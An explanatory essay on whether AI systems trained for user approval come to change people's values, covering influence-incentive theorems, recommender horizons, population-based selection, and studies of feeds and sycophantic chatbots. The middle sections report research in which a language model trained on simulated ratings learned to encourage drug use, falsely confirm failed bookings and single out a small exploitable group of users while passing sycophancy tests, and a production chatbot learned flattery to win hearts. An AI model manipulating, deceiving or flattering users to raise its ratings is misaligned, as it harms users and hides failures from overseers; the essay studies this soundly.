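where the maximum runs over all policies π₀ that never influence the person. If this holds, then every policy that maximizes real-time reward over a sufficiently long horizon influences the person. The horizon is the number of steps whose rewards count.

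If people will give higher ratings on average after the change than the system could ever get from them without it, then the system gains in the long run by changing them. The proof relies on the loss from making the change being fixed while the gain keeps accumulating. If making the change loses 1,000 points and then adds 2 points at each step, the system has made up the loss after 500 steps.

The theorem doesn't apply to Bob, because he returns to his natural state whenever the system does nothing. The conclusion about him comes from the sums in the table. If his conversion were permanent, the theorem would apply, and the average would be 100 after the influence, compared with 10 without it.

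The condition about averages is demanding. If a feed could not please people any better by changing them, the theorem gives no reason to expect influence. The theorem also doesn't specify how long the horizon must be, and in a real case it might be longer than any period over which a company measures results.

Influence can raise total reward even when the person never prefers it. In another example from the appendix, a person values inaction at 5 and influence at 0 in the first cognitive state, and at 25 and 20 in the second, so they prefer inaction in both. Yet three steps of inaction total 15, while two steps of influence followed by one of inaction total 0 + 20 + 25 = 45, because the influence makes the person rate both actions higher. A company would see its ratings triple, but the person would still oppose the influence if a survey asked about it. High approval after a change therefore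 doesn't guarantee endorsement, which is the gap between steps 3 and 4 of the argument.

### Why neither short nor long horizons solve the problem

If influencing people often increases reward only in the long run, one might train systems to optimize only the next step's reward, which would protect Bob. A short horizon rules out influence that takes many steps, and it leaves less time for other influence to make up for the reward lost in producing it. But it also hides damage that appears later.

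Carroll and colleagues illustrate this with clickbait, which draws a high response at first but then leaves users disillusioned with everything the system recommends. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a trusting user values real news at 5 and clickbait at 8 because the headline leads him to expect so much. After one piece of clickbait, he is disillusioned and values everything at 2. A system that looks only one step ahead shows him clickbait because 8 is higher than 5.

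A system that looks two steps ahead can get 8 + 2 = 10 by starting with clickbait, or 5 + 8 = 13 by showing news first and clickbait second, so it starts with news. If it replans at every step, it makes the same comparison each time and never shows the clickbait.

A longer horizon removes the incentive in this case, and according to Carroll and colleagues, avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. But a longer horizon would also make it worthwhile to convert Bob. Carroll and colleagues describe a hypothetical recommender whose designers lengthen the horizon to discourage clickbait, which allows the system to learn how to form addictive habits. They conclude that no choice of horizon is guaranteed to remove every influence incentive. In one contrived example in their appendix, a form of influence is optimal when the horizon is an odd number of steps and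 suboptimal when it is even.

### Selection without planning

The objection to Ammann's argument was that most recommenders optimize only for the user's next response.

The "next response" may be a measure that covers a long time. In 2016, for example, YouTube chose videos by how long it predicted the whole viewing session would last. Such a system simply picks the video with the highest prediction, but the company then retrains it on sessions that its choices helped produce. Suppose a certain kind of video puts viewers in a mood to be more absorbed by later recommendations. Sessions that include it run long, so the retrained system predicts long sessions for such videos and shows them more often.

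Carroll and colleagues argue that if the predictions are accurate enough, repeated retraining of this kind converges on the policy that long-range planning would have found. In effect, the system's horizon is as long as the longest period covered by any measure it optimizes. A feed that ranks posts partly by whether the user will return the next day therefore has a horizon of at least a day, even though it scores one post at a time. In practice, predictions are imperfect, users and content keep changing, and companies filter and reorder the results. Carroll and colleagues note that researchers have yet to study how much these factors weaken the effect.

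A/B tests can produce the same result with even simpler systems. Suppose a company has thousands of users like Bob and randomly assigns each one to a version of its service that never shows conspiracy content or one that always does, with each step lasting a day. The harmless version wins a two-day test by 20 to 0, but the conspiracy version wins a four-day test by 200 to 40. Neither version plans anything, but the length of the test has the same effect as the horizon. If the company ignores the first day because users are still getting used to the new version, the conspiracy version wins even the two-day test, by 100 to 10.

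Once the company has adopted the conspiracy version for everyone, the same procedure makes it hard to go back. Influenced users give the harmless version −100 on its first day and 10 on each later day, once they have returned to their natural state. Over four days it earns −70, while the conspiracy version earns 400. So a company that always keeps the higher-scoring version will never learn from such a test that its users once preferred the harmless one.

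Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied this kind of selection in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change that an algorithm causes in its own inputs, such as who uses a service or what they click on. They call an incentive *present* if a behavior would raise the score. It is *revealed* to a learner that would adopt the behavior given enough capacity and training, and *hidden* otherwise. A learner may not *pursue* even a revealed incentive, perhaps because the behavior is too hard to learn. A recommender trained only on the next click may never learn to change its users, even where doing so would raise its score.

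One of their experiments used a simple game in which a learner either cooperates or defects each round. By cooperating, it loses half a point in the current round and gains an extra point in the next. A learner that always cooperates earns 0 per round, while one that always defects earns −½. But training counted only the current round's reward, so a learner should defect, and with ordinary training learners almost always did.

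Krueger and colleagues then trained many learners side by side. At regular intervals, a procedure called population-based training replaced the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of high-scoring ones. Each learner still learned only from the current round, but those that happened to cooperate built up better scores, so the procedure copied them. Large populations with short intervals between replacements often ended up cooperating. Changing the selection method was enough to reveal an incentive that the training itself had hidden.

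They also simulated a news service with ten types of users and ten types of articles. When the service showed a type of user an article in the top position, users of that type became more interested in its topic, and they came back more often if the article interested them. The recommenders were trained to predict clicks. Selecting among 20 recommenders made predictions accurate sooner than ordinary training did, and it made users' interests drift faster and further. The mix of users also changed faster, typically until a single type dominated.

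The simulation had several limits. Krueger and colleagues built the drift into it, so even recommenders trained without selection changed their users. Selection increased the drift only among recommenders that were right more than 60 percent of the time. Below that level, selection was associated with less drift than ordinary training. The pattern also appeared only when the mix of users changed faster than their interests. The simulation scored recommenders on accuracy instead of approval, though the mechanism should work for any score that can rise when users change.

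A countermeasure worked in the game but not in the news simulation. Krueger and colleagues moved learners among copies of the game, so that when one cooperated, another collected the extra point. Cooperation then fell almost to the level of ordinary training. By analogy, a company might stop a test version from benefiting from its own influence by often reassigning users to different versions, but the failure in the news simulation is a reason not to rely on this.

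### Approval that rises because people leave

Average approval can also rise without anyone's values changing. Suppose a service has 100 users, of whom 60 rate it 8 out of 10 and 40 rate it 3. The average is 6. If 30 of the dissatisfied users quit and everyone else's rating stays the same, the average rises to about 7.3.

Krueger and colleagues point out that a training target can reward a recommender for driving away users who are harder to predict, since its accuracy can rise when they leave. In their example, a media outlet's inflammatory articles appeal to readers with extreme views and alienate moderate ones. The outlet's recommender then appears to be improving because its audience is now easier to please.

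When a dissatisfied user quits, a company that maximizes its average rating benefits because a low rating drops out of the average, but a company that maximizes total clicks loses every click that user might still have made. Sparr (2022) included this loss in a simulation for a master's thesis, *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*. The simulated users become dissatisfied when they are shown too much that they don't click on, and may then leave for good. When Sparr recommended content at random to 1,000 of them, they began leaving after about 30 recommendations, and all had gone by about 80. The learning system that Sparr trained without rewards for manipulation earned a point for every click and lost a point when a user left, in addition to losing that user's future clicks.

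A survey of all adults in the country with the video feed would include people who had deleted the app, but a survey inside the app would miss them. An endorsement rate of 80 percent in the app survey might therefore reflect who had stayed. A researcher has to follow the same people over time, including those who leave, to tell whether users changed their minds or the mix of users changed.

### From an incentive to an effect

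A system can have an influence incentive without being able to act on it. In Bob's case, it is assumed in the model that one showing is enough to convert him. Simulations make similar assumptions. Sparr describes one by Evans and Kasirzadeh in which a simple reinforcement-learning recommender learned to polarize its users. The designers had assumed that exposure to opposing political views pushes people further away from those views. Such work can show that a system will use a means of influence if it has one, but evidence that real systems have one must come from people.

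*Inferring trust in recommendation systems from brain, behavioural, and physiological data* (2025) reports a laboratory study in which participants used three music recommenders that differed in accuracy. Before each excerpt, the recommender predicted with equal probability that they would like or dislike it, and afterwards they rated the song from 1 to 9. The predictions shifted the ratings, particularly when participants trusted the system. So a recommendation can change how much people like what they hear, at least for the next few moments, but this result doesn't show whether it changes their taste in music a year later.

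People can also resist being influenced. In *The Feedback Loop Between Recommendation Systems and Reactive Users* (2025), a mathematical model with simulations, some users check their opinion after every eight recommendations and adjust how often they click. These users do about as well as users who never adjust when recommendations have little influence on opinions, but checking matters more when the influence is stronger. But this strategy depends on people noticing the drift and still objecting to it, and influenced Bob would no longer object.

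Chatbot users also adjust to their systems. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) reviews laboratory evidence that people reword their requests to get better answers and become less willing to use a model after seeing it make mistakes. In a study of real conversations over time, early exchanges shaped how people used the chatbot later. These changes in behavior need not involve any change in values. The paper also warns that simulated users can behave quite differently from real ones, depending on the task, so a strategy that raises approval in a simulation may fail with people.

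*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomized field experiment on how a live recommender responds to a change in its users. A platform ran a temporary content-moderation campaign meant to promote social good, which changed what people engaged with. The recommender learned from this behavior and shifted the mix of content in their feeds. Engagement remained higher after the campaign ended. The researchers attribute this largely to the recommender's adaptation rather than to persuasion by the campaign or novelty.

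The experiment therefore shows that a recommender can turn a brief change in behavior into a lasting one without anyone intending it. It doesn't show that the users' values changed, since they may have kept the same tastes and responded to a different feed. The recommender also didn't start the process, which it would have to do to change people in order to raise its own score.

The effects may also be small. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) discusses live tests in which a reinforcement-learning component in YouTube's recommender changed watch time by less than one percent. The company was trying to raise watch time, though it doesn't measure what people value. If the component changed watch time so little, one shouldn't assume that it greatly changes viewers' values as a side effect.

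Small effects can still add up over years of testing. If a hundred adopted changes each shifted some taste by half a percent, they would raise it by about 65 percent if every shift were upward, but by almost nothing if the shifts mostly cancelled out. Selection for approval would give the shifts a common direction only if they raised ratings enough, and soon enough, to affect which version won each test.

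## Whether people approve of influence once it has worked

Influenced Bob approves of conspiracy content because the example assigns it a value of +100 for him. The argument needs real people to behave in something like the same way. Exposure has to change them, which is step 2, and they have to approve of the result even if it did them no good, which is step 4. Researchers have tested parts of this on chatbots and social media feeds. It helps to put the same three questions to every study:

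1. Did exposure to the system change the person?
2. Did the changed person approve, and of what exactly?
3. Did the approval last once the exposure stopped or its consequences arrived?

The third question tests the strong version of step 4, in which tuning guarantees approval. If many people come to disapprove of an influence after living with its results, tuning does not guarantee approval, and a survey taken late enough still provides some information.

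### Ratings of conversations with Claude

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of approval, analyzed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Anthropic's chatbot Claude on Claude.ai between December 12 and 19, 2025. Sharma and McCain are listed as Anthropic researchers, so the company was in effect studying its own product. The other two authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*.

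The paper counts people as disempowered in a situation to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgments are not true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. A transcript seldom reveals what someone really values. The researchers therefore mostly measured *disempowerment potential*, meaning that a conversation was of a kind that could have one of these effects. They distinguished three types:

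- *Reality distortion potential* is mild if the chatbot lets a wrong statistic stand, and severe if it confirms a delusion, such as a government plot against the user.
- *Value judgment distortion potential* is moderate if the user regularly asks the chatbot to settle what is right and wrong, and severe if the user trusts no other moral guidance.
- *Action distortion potential* is mild if the user asks whether to send a message now, and severe if the user hands over many decisions in different parts of life.

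Two models classified the conversations, and no researcher read them. The smaller model first screened out irrelevant ones, such as requests for coding help. The larger, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe for each type. More than 95 percent of its ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a loose standard on a four-level scale, because "moderate" counts as close enough when a person would have chosen "mild".

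According to Anthropic's summary of the study, about 1 in 1,300 conversations had severe potential for reality distortion, 1 in 2,100 for value judgment distortion, and 1 in 6,000 for action distortion. Mild potential was more common, at between 1 in 50 and 1 in 70 conversations for each type. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some type, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software.

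The researchers also looked for signs in the text that potential distortion had become actual, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations (roughly 720) and of distorted actions in 0.018 percent (roughly 270). They found no case of distorted value judgments, the type closest to a preference shift. This is weak evidence that none occurred, because the analysis covered one conversation at a time, and a change in someone's values over a year of daily use would not show in any single transcript.

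Even the cases with visible signs don't show that Claude changed the person. Users typically arrived with a suspicion, asked Claude to confirm it, and built on the confirmation. Without a comparison group, nobody can tell how many would have reached the same belief alone or with a search engine.

To measure approval, Sharma and colleagues used a second sample, made up of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. For all three types of distortion, conversations with moderate or severe potential for it received a larger share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. Where there were signs that distortion had actually occurred, the share was well below average for value judgments and actions, but still above average for beliefs.

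The summaries of individual patterns fit this split. Users who had sent a partner or relative a message that Claude drafted came back with remarks such as "it wasn't me". But users who had adopted conspiracy theories canceled subscriptions, ended relationships or prepared public announcements, and most still believed the theory when the conversation ended.

The method partly explains why people seem to approve of conversations that left them with false beliefs but not of those that led to bad decisions. Suppose 100 people send a breakup message that Claude wrote, and 80 are content with it while 20 return to say they regret it. An analysis that looks for expressions of regret will flag the 20 and miss most of the 80, so the flagged conversations will have poor ratings although most senders were satisfied. Sharma and colleagues explain the low ratings by noting that the signs of distorted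 actions and value judgments often include regret. The signs of false beliefs include remarks like "you've opened my eyes", and people who write that rarely click thumbs-down.

We therefore can't estimate from the ratings how often people who act on a chatbot's advice come to regret it. The ratings do indicate that some people rate an influence highly while it is misleading them, and that some withdraw their approval when they notice a bad result. These withdrawals are evidence against the strong version of step 4, at least for influence whose effects show up quickly.

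The sample has other weaknesses. Few people click either button, and those who do tend to have had an unusually good or bad experience. Each rating covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. The share of rated conversations with moderate or severe potential rose over the year, but this could reflect a change in the model, its users, or who left ratings.

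A company that trained directly on these thumbs ratings would reward the conversations with more potential for distortion. Sharma and colleagues checked whether Anthropic's usual training signal does the same. They tested a preference model, which scores answers by what raters tend to prefer, on 360 prompts written to invite disempowering replies. Choosing the answers it scored highest neither raised nor lowered the share of disempowering ones by much.

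The users with false beliefs come closest to step 4, because they approve and have been harmed. But their approval depends on a factual mistake. If such a user learns that nobody is following him, he can withdraw his thumbs-up without changing his standards. The people in the country with the video feed have no comparable fact to discover, because their standards themselves have changed.

### Training on approval, with simulated and real users

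Ratings of existing conversations don't show what a chatbot would learn if a company trained it to get good ratings. Micah Carroll, who also led the work on Bob and Alice, helped test this in an earlier experiment, described in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took a small open model that had already received safety training and had other language models play the users and rate its replies. They then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings, and repeated the process.

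The researchers built four settings. In the first, users told a chatbot therapist about a temptation such as drug use and rated it well if it encouraged them. In the second, users wanted to book a ticket but could not see that the booking tool had failed. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time. In the fourth, they asked about politics. Within a few rounds, the model learned to encourage drug use, claim that failed bookings had gone through, leave out the drawbacks of the harmful act, and agree with extreme political views.

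The researchers then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2 percent of the simulated users reward encouragement, while the others preferred sound advice. The model learned to recognize the 2 percent from details of their background and encouraged only them. A reviewer would have found nothing wrong in 98 of 100 conversations, and standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity showed no difference between the trained model and the original.

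The countermeasures had mixed results. Mixing safety examples into the training data did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when they made up three-quarters of the data. When another model removed problematic conversations before each training round, the chatbot stopped lying about bookings but began talking users out of making them, for example by raising doubts about the weather at the destination.

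The experiment is evidence for step 3, because the model learned the available ways of raising approval through training, without anyone looking for them. It can't answer the three questions about people, because the users were language models whose reactions the researchers wrote into the instructions. In the third setting, a simulated user who took the harmful step then had a good experience, which could raise the ratings that followed. Williams and colleagues call that setup unrealistic, but argue that the results still matter if even a small minority of real users give such ratings.

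They also trained over longer conversations of up to ten steps, which in theory should lead to more manipulation. Harmful behavior did not increase noticeably compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the prediction remains untested in this setting.

Companies have since trained models on the reactions of real users, as OpenAI did before the GPT-4o episode. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to do this with the heart emoji that users can attach to its chatbot's replies. Users give hearts to only about 1 reply in 1,000. The team chose this signal partly because it correlated with return visits. When the share of replies that a new user hearted was 10 percentage points higher on the first day, the user's odds of still being active in the second week were 8 percent higher.

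They trained a model to predict hearts and added its prediction to the chatbot's existing rewards, which were weighted 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety. The predicted heart had a weight of 0.1 in one version, 0.3 in another and zero in the baseline. In a live test with at least a million prompts per version, the 0.1 weight raised the rate of hearts by 9.7 percent and the 0.3 weight raised it by 28 percent. If the baseline rate was near the usual 1 heart per 1,000 replies, the larger gain brought it to about 1.3.

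Scores for helpfulness and safety fell, and helpfulness fell further at the higher weight. The chatbot's tone became more "positive and bubbly". Under heavy optimization, it learned to close with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!", because people often leave a heart when they end a conversation warmly. People seldom give hearts to refusals, even when refusing is right, so the new reward also discouraged caution.

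*CharacterFlywheel*, a 2026 report from a second production team on improving a deployed chatbot, reaches a stricter conclusion. It finds predicted thumbs-up ratings unsuitable for direct training because models learn to exploit them. Users often skip the button when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it after a concrete answer, so the prediction favors wordy answers over useful questions. They also tend to click at the end of a conversation, when people are saying thanks and good night, which rewards flattery. The team now uses the predictions only as one of several scores for ranking candidate answers, so approval still has some influence on what the model learns.

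These reports confirm with real users that optimizing for approval changes a chatbot in ways nobody requested, though affectionate sign-offs are much milder than encouraging drug use. The chatbot's new manner can fully explain the extra hearts. Neither team reports whether the users had changed, so the results support step 1 but provide little evidence about step 2.

### Advice that takes the user's side

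Experiments on sycophantic advice do measure changes in people. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science* in March, is the broadest. It first measures how common such advice is. Across 11 leading models, chatbots affirmed users' actions 49 percent more often than humans did. The team also tested the models on posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. When the community had ruled against the writer, the models sided with the writer 51 percent of the time.

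Three experiments with 2,405 Americans tested how this affects people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of these quarrels and read a reply that either supported or criticized them. In the third, 800 participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterward, participants in all three experiments rated how right they had been and how willing they were to apologize or otherwise make amends.

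In the live conversations, people whose chatbot sided with them rated themselves about 1 point (25 percent) higher on a 7-point scale of being in the right, and they were half a point (10 percent) less willing to make amends. The differences were larger in the imagined quarrels, where participants also wrote a letter to the other person. In these letters, 75 percent of those who had read criticism apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50 percent of those who had read support.

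The same people liked the adviser that had changed their judgment. They rated supportive replies 9 to 15 percent higher in quality, trusted the source more, and were 13 percent more inclined to return to it. Many described the sycophantic chatbot as objective or fair. Telling participants that the advice came from an AI lowered their opinion of it but did not reduce its effect on their judgment, which would make it hard for people to correct their own survey answers for the influence.

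The answer to the first two questions is therefore yes, with some qualifications. Cheng and colleagues compared a chatbot that approved of the user's conduct with one that disapproved, so some of the difference may come from the criticism. They had no neutral version because people in their trials often took neutral replies as mild support. In the live study, nobody outside the quarrel knew who had been at fault, and some participants may have been right to feel more confident. Participants approved of the adviser, but no one asked whether they were glad to feel less need to apologize. The third question remains open because participants gave all their ratings straight after one conversation.

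*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a longer study by some of the same researchers. They assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic chatbot, a neutral one, a challenging one or none. Those with a chatbot discussed personal matters with it twelve times over three weeks. The researchers chose topics where reassurance could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. All three chatbots used the same model with different instructions, and a second pass removed any leftover praise from the neutral one's replies.

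Over the three weeks, participants consistently found the sycophantic chatbot more helpful than the neutral one. They also felt increasingly understood by it, although it had no memory of earlier conversations. By the end, they were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to it as to friends and family.

Meanwhile they reported less satisfaction with their real social lives, at 5.51 on a 7-point scale compared with 5.70 in the neutral group. The difference is small, about 0.2 standard deviations, and comes from an exploratory measure. They spent as much time with other people as before. According to the researchers' analysis, the chatbot lowered satisfaction because it seemed to understand people almost as well as friends and family did, which made ordinary conversation seem worse by comparison.

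Of the chatbot studies, this one comes closest to the pattern in step 4, in which a system leaves people somewhat worse off in one respect and they keep rating it highly. But participants had little chance to connect this effect with the chatbot. Someone who finds dinner with a friend slightly dull is unlikely to blame a chatbot, and the surveys did not suggest it. The study also ended when the exposure did, so we don't know whether satisfaction recovered or whether people came to see the three weeks differently.

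The sycophantic chatbot had no detectable effect, compared with the neutral one, on how people felt in general, how open they were to being wrong, or how well they felt other people understood them. In a further experiment with 1,099 people, a single conversation with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other party to a quarrel more or consider that person's view less. This result makes it more likely that criticism from the comparison chatbot contributed to the results in *Science*, although the two teams asked somewhat different questions.

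Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 other people try all three styles without labels and choose one to continue with. A majority, 54.6 percent, chose the sycophantic chatbot, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who chose it mostly said it understood them best or was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the other participants to give the most useful advice as a reason for their choice. Participants had exchanged only three messages with each chatbot, so their choices predict what people will pick at the start, but not what they would pick after noticing a drawback.

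### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The best recent evidence on feeds is a randomized experiment on X in the summer of 2023, a few months after Milli and colleagues audited the platform's ranking. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic "For you" feed or the chronological "Following" feed for about seven weeks. They ran the experiment without X's cooperation, and 4,965 people completed the final survey.

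About a quarter of the participants had used the chronological feed before the experiment, and the rest had used the algorithmic one. Random assignment within each group therefore showed the effect of switching the algorithm on for chronological users and off for algorithmic users.

Switching it on moved political opinions to the right, by 0.12 standard deviations on an index of all the policy and news questions. Those who switched were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans stress, such as immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 points more likely to call the criminal investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favorably. The effect seems to have come mainly from Republicans and independents. Party loyalty, hostility between the parties and satisfaction with life did not change measurably.

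Switching the algorithm off moved the same index by 0.02 standard deviations, which is indistinguishable from zero, even though this group was three times as large.

The likely reason is that people had changed their own feeds by following new accounts. The algorithm showed more posts by conservative activists, and some users who saw them began to follow those accounts. Turning off the algorithm doesn't undo those follows, and the chronological feed also shows posts from followed accounts. At the end of the study, the share of posts by conservative accounts would have been 9 percentage points higher in the chronological feeds of people who had been switched to the algorithm.

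This result is consistent with a lasting change and is often read as showing a permanent one, but the design doesn't quite test permanence. The study did not switch the algorithm on and then off again for any participant. The people who left the algorithm had long used it, and those who joined had deliberately avoided it until then. The two groups also differed in age and education, among other things. Adjusting for measured differences like these did not remove the contrast, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that unmeasured differences, such as a desire for control, might explain part of it.

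On the first question, X's feed changed some opinions, but a view about a criminal investigation is a belief or attitude, and may be much easier to change than what someone admires. The evidence on the second question is only indirect. People who were switched to the algorithm were 5 percentage points less likely to cut back on X, and they chose to follow the new accounts. Both are forms of engagement, and the survey did not ask whether people were glad their opinions had changed. Most of them probably didn't know about the change.

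That choice to follow complicates any later endorsement. A user who looks at his feed two years later will find accounts he picked himself, and may reasonably feel that his opinions are his own. He won't see the algorithm's part in introducing him to those accounts.

During the 2020 American election, academics working with Meta ran a similar experiment on Facebook and Instagram, replacing the algorithmic feed with a chronological one for some users. According to Gauthier and colleagues' summary, these users saw noticeably different political content and used the platforms less, but their attitudes and polarization did not detectably change. Related studies on Meta's platforms also found no effect from like-minded content, although users saw plenty of it.

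These null results count against the idea that feeds easily remake people's politics. They are less decisive about whether feeds had already done so, because the main experiment switched an algorithm off after years of use. The 2023 experiment on X would also have suggested that the algorithm does nothing if it had only tested switching it off. Still, a null result is what we would expect if the algorithm had no effect, and nobody has tested switching it on for Facebook. The 2023 findings also come from one platform under one owner, with a feed that happened to favor one side.

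### Leaving the platform

A more drastic test removes the whole service. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media*, Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues (2020) paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the 2018 midterm elections and compared them with users who kept their accounts. The main comparison covered only people willing to deactivate for about $100 or less, so it excluded those most attached to the service.

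Those who left spent more time offline, including with friends and family. They knew less about the news, and their political views became less polarized. Their well-being improved slightly, by about 0.09 standard deviations. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that deactivation can have political effects when a chronological feed has none because deactivation also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. A second deactivation study, during the 2020 election, found a shift away from Trump in self-reported votes, but the result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

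Unusually, the 2018 experiment asked people to judge the change in their own lives. About 80 percent of those who deactivated Facebook said it had been good for them. Weeks later they were still using the app about a fifth less than the comparison group, and they asked for less money to give it up again. For many users, then, approval of the service weakened once the exposure stopped, although most returned to it.

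Those answers are somewhat ambiguous, like any later endorsement, because four weeks away may also have changed the people who gave them. But nobody had tested hundreds of kinds of break and kept the ones with the best reviews, so the particular reason to distrust approval in the five steps doesn't apply here. The measured gain in well-being is also consistent with the answers.

Economists have also asked users whether they would rather a platform did not exist. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2023) offered American college students money to deactivate TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. Participants asked for an average of $59 to leave TikTok and $47 to leave Instagram if other students stayed on. Economists would usually infer that the apps were worth that much to them.

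The researchers then asked about a deactivation that would include most students at the same university. On average, participants would pay $28 to have everyone, including themselves, leave TikTok, and $10 for Instagram. The two answers are consistent because a student whose friends arrange everything on an app loses a lot by leaving alone, yet might be happier if the friends arranged things some other way. People can therefore use a service every day for years and still wish it didn't exist.

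This is the clearest evidence against the strong version of step 4, as applied to today's feeds. These students had grown up with social media, so they should have been content with it if exposure guaranteed approval. But these platforms are tuned largely for engagement and return visits, and the argument allows for regret in that case. The students were also judging the platforms as they were, and were not asked whether their own values had changed.

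### The answers compared

None of these studies measured endorsement of a culture-wide change over years. The longest experiment, Meta's in 2020, lasted about three months, and the researchers changed curation only for individuals or small groups within a society that otherwise stayed the same. Participants could still compare themselves with friends whose feeds or chatbots had not changed. In the country with the video feed, everybody would have changed together, so people would lack that comparison. An experiment that assigns different feeds to different individuals cannot reproduce this condition.

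| Study | Did exposure change people? | Did they approve? | Did approval last? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues, Claude conversations | Signs of distorted beliefs in 1 in 2,100 conversations and actions in 1 in 5,600, with no comparison group | Yes, above-average ratings for potentially distorting conversations | Not where people voiced regret; yes where they still held false beliefs |
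| Williams and colleagues, simulated users | No real people involved | The researchers specified how users reacted | Not tested |
| Han and colleagues, training on hearts | Not measured | Yes, up to 28 percent more hearts | Not measured |
| Cheng and colleagues, advice on quarrels | Yes, surer of being right and less willing to make amends | Yes, of the adviser | Not measured |
| Ibrahim and colleagues, three weeks of advice | Slightly less satisfied with social life; several null results | Yes, of the chatbot | Through three weeks of use; no follow-up |
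| Gauthier and colleagues, X's algorithm | Some political opinions, but not partisanship or polarization | They used X more; nobody asked about the change | Not measured; switching off left opinions as they were |
| Meta 2020 feed experiment | No detectable effect of switching off | Not asked about any change; use fell | Not measured |
| Allcott and colleagues, leaving Facebook | Yes, less polarized and slightly happier after leaving | About 80 percent called the break good for them | They valued and used Facebook less afterward |
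| Bursztyn and colleagues, TikTok and Instagram | Not measured | On average, users would pay to have everyone leave | Not measured |

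## How much the approval is worth as evidence

Two numbers decide how much the survey about the video feed is worth, and none of the experiments supplies them. One is the probability that most people would endorse the change if it had served them. The other is the probability that they would endorse it if it had not. The first divided by the second is the *likelihood ratio*, which turns the odds an observer gave before the survey into the odds to give afterward:

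odds after = odds before × likelihood ratio

Invented figures can at least show what step 5 of the argument requires.

### Favorable and unfavorable surveys

Suppose an observer starts at even odds that a change served people. Suppose also that, without optimization for approval, the probability that most people endorse the change is 0.8 if it served them and 0.2 if it did not. The likelihood ratio is 4, so a favorable survey raises the observer's probability that the change served people from 0.50 to 0.80. Now suppose that years of selection for approval have raised the two endorsement probabilities to 0.95 and 0.85. The ratio falls to about 1.12, and the same survey result raises the observer's probability only from 0.50 to about 0.53. If both endorsement probabilities are 1, as in the strong version of step 4, the ratio is 1 and the survey result is not evidence either way.

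An unfavorable survey has a likelihood ratio too, which we get by subtracting each probability from 1.

| Probability of endorsement if the change served people | If it did not | Observer's probability after endorsement | After disapproval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.53 | 0.25 |
| 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | Cannot occur |

In the second row, disapproval has probability 0.05 if the change served people and 0.15 if it did not. This ratio is 1 to 3, compared with 1 to 4 before optimization, so disapproval has become slightly weaker evidence as well. In the third row, the ratio is 0.02 to 0.15, or 1 to 7.5, so disapproval has become stronger evidence. The difference depends on why some people still disapprove. Their regret is very informative if they disapprove mostly because the change hurt them badly enough to overcome the tuning, and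 much less informative if they would have complained about any change.

Either way, unfavorable results become rare. With the figures in the second row and even starting odds, nine surveys in ten would be favorable, and the observer would learn almost nothing from them.

A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged. Endorsement is evidence of *harm* only when the ratio is below 1, meaning people endorse harmful changes more readily than beneficial ones. That could happen if flattery pleases people more than useful criticism does, or if a good education makes people harder to please. The thumbs-up ratings of Claude conversations point in this direction, since conversations with more potential for distortion earned a larger share of them. But the five steps alone give no reason to expect a ratio below 1.

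### Why a million approvals are not a million witnesses

The survey might seem more convincing if a million people had answered it. If people's errors were independent, the likelihood ratios of their endorsements would multiply. With a ratio of only 1.1 each, a hundred endorsements in a row would raise even odds to nearly 14,000 to 1.

The ratios multiply only if each person's answer gives new information. If the same feed has taught everyone to admire performers, we can predict the other answers after a few people say yes, whether or not the change served them. In the extreme case, the feed fixes everyone's answer, and a million endorsements are no more evidence than one.

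Francis Galton's farmers are the usual example of a crowd that judges well. *Improving Collective Estimations Using Resistance to Social Influence* recounts that the median of their 784 independent guesses at the weight of a slaughtered ox was better than any single guess. When people learn one another's guesses, they move toward the common ones, so a biased crowd agrees more closely on a value that may be far from the truth. According to *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, the standard account of why crowds judge well assumes that individual errors are not positively correlated and that people are right on average. A feed that shifts everyone's standards in one direction violates both assumptions, even if its viewers never speak to each other. *Jury Theorems*, a survey of the mathematics of majority voting, also calls independence "highly problematic"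 even among voters who do not communicate.

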